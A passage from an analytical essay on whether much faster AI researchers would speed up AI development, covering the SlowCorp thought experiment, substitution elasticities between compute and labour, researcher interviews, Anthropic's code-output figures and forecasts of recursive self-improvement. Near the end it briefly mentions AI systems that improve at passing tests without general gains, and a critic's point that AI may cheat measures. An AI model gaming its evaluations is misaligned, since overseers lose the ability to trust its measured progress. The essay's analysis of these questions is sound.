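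Missing judgment fits the TASTE results best and Kirgis and colleagues' study fairly well, since the agents in that study could build whatever they decided to build. It also fits what mathematicians say about their own work. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Litt, who finds that formulating the crucial intermediate results is often much harder than proving them. Every conjecture in Adamczewski and Bloom's test was already formulated. Alpöge, who chose the directions for the Riemann proof, told a Turkish broadcaster in 2014 that solving the problem was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

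However, judgment and checking are hard to separate. If Reed is right that skills need practice with real feedback, models may judge research proposals poorly because nobody can tell them quickly which proposals were good. Even the human experts are an unreliable standard, with an estimated agreement of only 77%.

The contrast between brilliant mathematics and poor research is also partly a contrast between newer and older models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which both did badly on Epoch AI's task, also settled none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, although Fable 5 did help Alpöge find a counterexample to another famous conjecture in July. The studies also tried very different numbers of problems. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tried only three between them, and at OpenAI's success rate of about one in eleven, a model would fail all three about three-quarters of the time.

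Neither excuse applies to the November rerun of TASTE, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance on research proposals. That same month, Khanna and colleagues credited the model with the main ideas of their algorithm. That model, at least, really is worse at judging research than at proving things.

### Two readings of the gap

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what the models can do.

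Dwarkesh Patel drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same autumn. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

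Patel has a good precedent in Litt's remark about the Riemann hypothesis, which was reasonable at the time but out of date within a year and a half. A weakness in today's models is therefore poor evidence about the models of 2028. Patel's inference is also more plausible for AI research than for most subjects, because much of that work consists of raising a score, as the alignment agents did. Extending it to every field by 2030 is much harder to justify, because historians and doctors have nothing like the century of precisely stated open problems that mathematicians had, or the program that could mark their answers. The rerun of TASTE also gives no sign that progress in proving theorems improves judgment.

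### How much of this is speed?

These cases do not isolate the effect of speed, because the models also differ from people in what they know, how they were trained and how many copies can run at once. Bloom credits knowledge as much as patience for the unit distance result. GPT-6 Astra settled two Erdős conjectures while GPT-5.6 Sol settled none on the same budget, so longer thinking time alone does not explain the newer model's success.

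Some AI results look like ordinary human work done faster. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system slightly improved the best known answer on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. At three months each, 67 problems would take one person about 17 years, or about six days at 1,000 times human speed.

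The Riemann hypothesis is different, because people had already spent so long on it. If ten mathematicians had been working on it at any given time since 1859, they would have spent 1,670 years in total, well over the scientist's thousand. So the amount of thinking cannot have been the only thing missing. But most of those years passed before anyone had Stepanov's proof or the later theory that Alpöge used, and no one person could carry forward everything the others had learned. A scientist who started in 2026 would have had those tools from the first day and a thousand years to use them. Nobody has run that experiment, but Alpöge and Claude needed only six weeks with the same tools.

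## How much faster AI research would go with faster researchers

Better AI models can do more of the work of producing the next ones, whereas proving the Riemann hypothesis would not make the next mathematician any cleverer. Forecasters want to know whether this feedback loop could cause an intelligence explosion, so they have worked out in unusual detail what much faster researchers would achieve.

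AI researchers also have to wait for experiments, just as biologists have to wait for cell cultures to grow. Testing a new training method on a real model takes chips and time, however fast its inventor thinks.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, compares three imaginary AI companies. Greenblatt, who wrote most of it, studies AI safety, and Lifland worked on *AI 2027*. The companies have the same total amount of computing, equal to one H100 (an Nvidia chip) running for about ten million years, but very different staff.

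| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | No better than the median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has expanded fast | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

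AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so its fifty years of subjective time pass in one calendar year.

Greenblatt and Lifland ask how long NormalCorp would need to match all of SlowCorp's algorithmic progress, meaning the better methods that let a company get the same ability from less computation. Greenblatt guesses at most a tenth of NormalCorp's year, or about five weeks. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

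That is a large acceleration, but it is small compared with the increase in labour. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff, each with 50 times the working time, which gives it 2,500 times as many hours of work, and its staff are also better. Even someone who expects AI research to speed up dramatically thinks that most of the extra thinking would be wasted.

### Is the step up as large as the step down?

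The argument depends on symmetry, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons the symmetry might fail. Large teams duplicate work, so adding people helps less and less. They allow for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while raising AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold, assuming each change is worth about a factor of three. People would also spend much of a week getting started, so Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks if one seems unfair. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only brings everyone else up to their level. If a few exceptional people make most of the discoveries, losing them hurts more than adding others like them helps.

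A wheat farmer with a sensible balance of land and water would lose most of the crop if the water fell a hundredfold, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. AI companies presumably balance their spending on chips and staff too, so speeding up their researchers might likewise help much less than slowing them down would hurt. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing power behind AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years after AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, and research kept advancing. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and run the same thought experiment, with our NormalCorp as their AutomatedCorp. If they concluded that the extra speed would hardly help, they would be wrong.

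One unconvinced commenter on the essay pointed out that SlowCorp could not finish an ordinary large training run in a week, and that nobody today knows what to do with 625,000 chips per person. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its experiments long ago and would do much better. On this view, SlowCorp fails partly because the change is so sudden, so its failure is a poor guide to the value of labour. AutomatedCorp would have less trouble with a sudden change because it has fifty subjective years to adapt.

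A more damaging objection is that research may be limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those almost as large as the company's biggest training run, rather than by computing power as such. The biggest runs have grown along with the supply of chips. If useful experiments had to grow too, the ten-million-fold increase in computing power allowed larger experiments but not many more of them. It would then be no guide to a company whose thinking grows 2,500-fold while its number of experiments stays the same.

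Under Greenblatt and Lifland's assumptions, the number of training runs AutomatedCorp could do depends heavily on the size of each run. They suppose that by the time such AI researchers exist, a run that matches GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, will take about 15,000 chip-hours. AutomatedCorp would have enough compute for nearly six million of these runs. They also suppose that training the AI researchers took about 10^28 operations. At the same rate, the company would have enough compute for only about thirty runs of that size.

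Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim lower and perfect models a thousand times smaller, which would allow about 30,000 runs at the full target size. He estimated that working at the smaller scale would set the company back a little over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it would make that up in less than three months, but this assumes the speedup that the objector doubts. The objector also doubted that experiments on models as small as GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to reasoning models, because GPT-2 was too weak to show whether such methods work. But the strongest form of this objection would rule out discoveries that did carry over to larger models. Companies still use the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, although its inventors tested it in 2017 on models that are tiny by current standards. Some discoveries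 carry over and others don't, and nobody has counted how many do.

### Thinking and computing power in one formula

Economists express this kind of disagreement with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of each input. A common one is

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r),

where Y is research output, K is computing power, L is thinking and a is the weight on computing power. The number r determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r).

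If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and output can't rise above a ceiling unless the company gets more chips.

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and a is 0.5. Thinking then increases 1,000 times while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and output is

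Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2,

which is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. With an elasticity of 0.8, r is −0.25, and

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^(−0.25))^(−4) ≈ 0.589^(−4) ≈ 8.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 50 times the thinking | Output with 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.89 | 5.6 | 16 | About 325 |
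| 1 | 7.1 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 19 | 330 | None |

A modest change in the elasticity, from 0.5 to 1, raises the benefit of a thousandfold speed-up from a factor of 2 to a factor of 32. Most of the dispute about AI research is over where in this range the true value lies.

The formula also shows when the argument from SlowCorp works. With an elasticity of 1, a fiftyfold cut in thinking divides output by 7, and a fiftyfold increase multiplies it by 7. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut divides output by about 25, while the same increase less than doubles it. A person can therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would be crippled and AutomatedCorp barely better off, provided they think the elasticity is low and today's companies are near the balance point. Greenblatt's aliens example is an objection to the second belief.

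His guess of 20 times corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.9 if all 2,500 times the labour is useful, and about 1.2 after his allowance for duplicated work. Both calculations set a to 0.5 and leave out the better quality of the staff. So he is in effect guessing that the elasticity is close to 1.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies bought as prices changed. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying a great deal more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. With w for wages and c for the price of computing, the formula above implies that a company which keeps its costs down will choose

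ln(K/L) = elasticity × ln(w/c) + a constant.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this model to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well within the range where more thinking can make up for fewer chips.

They then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its main models. This gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

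The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity is 2 if we measure the amount of computing. But suppose the company's main models also take 100 times as much computing to train. Each near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much, and the company still runs the same number per researcher, so the elasticity is zero if we measure experiments.

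Better statistics can't settle which of these readings is right, because they use different definitions of an experiment. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second estimate, which controls for training computing. Since they had calculated research computing from training computing, that control leaves little for prices to explain. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

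They say their alternative versions gave qualitatively similar results, but one way of calculating the price of computing reduced the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below 1 implies a ceiling, although at 0.89 the ceiling is very high. The data therefore don't firmly support even the more optimistic reading.

The elasticity matters more for an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips than for a single speed-up. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If the elasticity is below 1, the extra labour eventually runs into the ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop can sustain itself as long as ideas don't become harder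 to find too quickly.

### A threshold instead of an elasticity

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and offers no new elasticity. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That ratio is nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect their estimates if the actual ratio stayed constant for ten years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

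Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or, much more cheaply, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. In the meantime, they calculate how useful better models would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × 6.5 > 1.

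A capability point is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single score. The 6.5 figure comes from how scores have risen with computing power, and it means that a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Progress therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by about 15%.

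Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score actually raises engineers' output by 9% or less. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

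The conclusion is sensitive to the first number in the condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would make the return to research about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which a true fourfold gain would already exceed. A twofold gain, or 4.4% a point, would still fall short. The paper is more useful for showing which numbers AI companies should publish than for judging whether the loop is already strong enough.

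Human labour may also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit the gain from speeding up the others. It leaves the question of shortages of computing power for experiments to future work.

### Five researchers' guesses

AI researchers can at least say what they wait for. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. In this scenario, the copies run on their own chips, and the supply of chips keeps growing at its usual rate.

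| Researcher | Time to make the progress that would normally take longer | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3, rising to between 5 and 10 |

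Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. With the formula above and equal weights, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times as much thinking implies an elasticity between 0.5 and a little over 0.9, or somewhat higher if the copies duplicate each other's work. All five guesses are therefore compatible with the inputs being complements and with research going much faster.

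The researchers disagreed most about how much more they could learn from each experiment by thinking better. Estimates of the gain from eliminating every bug ranged from 5% to fivefold. Researcher 3 thought better priorities might speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, whereas researcher 4 thought they hardly mattered. Some of the disagreement comes from what people count as a bug. One researcher included experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question, and a careful thinker could avoid many of those.

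They also disagreed about whether small experiments could replace large ones. Coding accounts for most of the cost of a small experiment, so fast programmers could run many more. But one researcher who runs near-frontier experiments raised the same objection about them, warning that some techniques fail at small scale and succeed with more computing power. The researcher's example was generative adversarial networks, an earlier method of making images.

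The interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models and before agents could write most of a company's code. The sample is also poor, with only five people, whom the interviewers knew and who probably expected fast progress, so their reasons are more useful than their numerical estimates.

### Code and progress at Anthropic

By 2026, AI companies already had extra labour from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that Anthropic, in a filing for its stock market listing, put average code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September.

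Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define what counts as a contribution or say how much of the code people had to correct. More code also does not necessarily mean more research. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company suspected the true figure was somewhat lower.

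Another measure is the share of research that AI leads. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. If the 26% took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so people probably did much of the rest faster too.

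None of these figures measures how quickly the models themselves improve. Time horizons come closer, and they now double in about half the time they used to, so by this measure AI is improving roughly twice as fast. AI systems doing research cannot account for all of this speedup, since it began around the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic says Claude was writing only a few percent of the company's code until early 2025.

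So far, code has increased perhaps 45-fold while progress has about doubled. These figures don't support an elasticity of 0.5, because code is only part of research labour, the supply of chips was also growing, and the models that people could test in November came partly from work done before the largest increase in code. If the extra code matters, its effect should appear in the models of 2027.

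Anthropic's experiments suggest that the extra labour already helps with some research tasks. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

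People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as the objection about near-frontier experiments predicts. In Epoch AI's test, models recovered only a small part of a human training method's gain, which also suggests that a great deal of AI labour can produce little research.

Anthropic argues that choosing the right problem matters less than it seems, because breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reason to expect AI labour to be useful even without excellent judgment. But Anthropic also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how fast. If so, automating researchers would not make those tools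 and resources less scarce. Anthropic also expects human review of AI-written code to become a bottleneck if people can't keep up.

### Forecasts from November 2026

Ege Erdil, whose argument about chip speeds appeared earlier, now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debates the question with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which better AIs use a fixed pool of chips so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

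Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a great deal, and he expects weaknesses such as needing too much data to disappear quickly once it does.

Ten years in six months is a twentyfold speed-up, the same as Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI researchers to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. Those models are about six years apart, so this is roughly a sixfold speed-up, well within the range of the 2024 interviews. That is milder than his conclusion, superintelligence by 2030, suggests. He reaches that conclusion because he thinks another six years' worth of progress would be enough, which is a separate claim from how fast research can go.

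Other forecasts fall on both sides of Erdil's. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked about a threefold acceleration in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The median expert gave it a 20% chance by 2029, and the median forecaster with an outstanding record gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. His forecast is about automation, so someone who accepts it could still expect a chip shortage to keep the acceleration small.

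Erdil's caution fits the measurements better than Kokotajlo's confidence, because the available estimates of the elasticity disagree completely and the only visible acceleration so far is about twofold. But this evidence doesn't come close to justifying certainty that research will stay slow. Even with an elasticity of 0.8, thinking a thousand times faster would speed up research eightfold.

Patel also has to show that faster AI research would produce generally capable machines. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms and passing tests while its other abilities lag behind. Patel admits that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace his video editor. He replies that learning methods tend to be general. He points to the transformer, a tool for translation that turned out to be good at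 writing and making images. He adds that researchers can measure general progress, for example by how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. One of his critics answered that defining measures an AI can't cheat is most of the work. A faster researcher would still have to do that work before the speed helped much.
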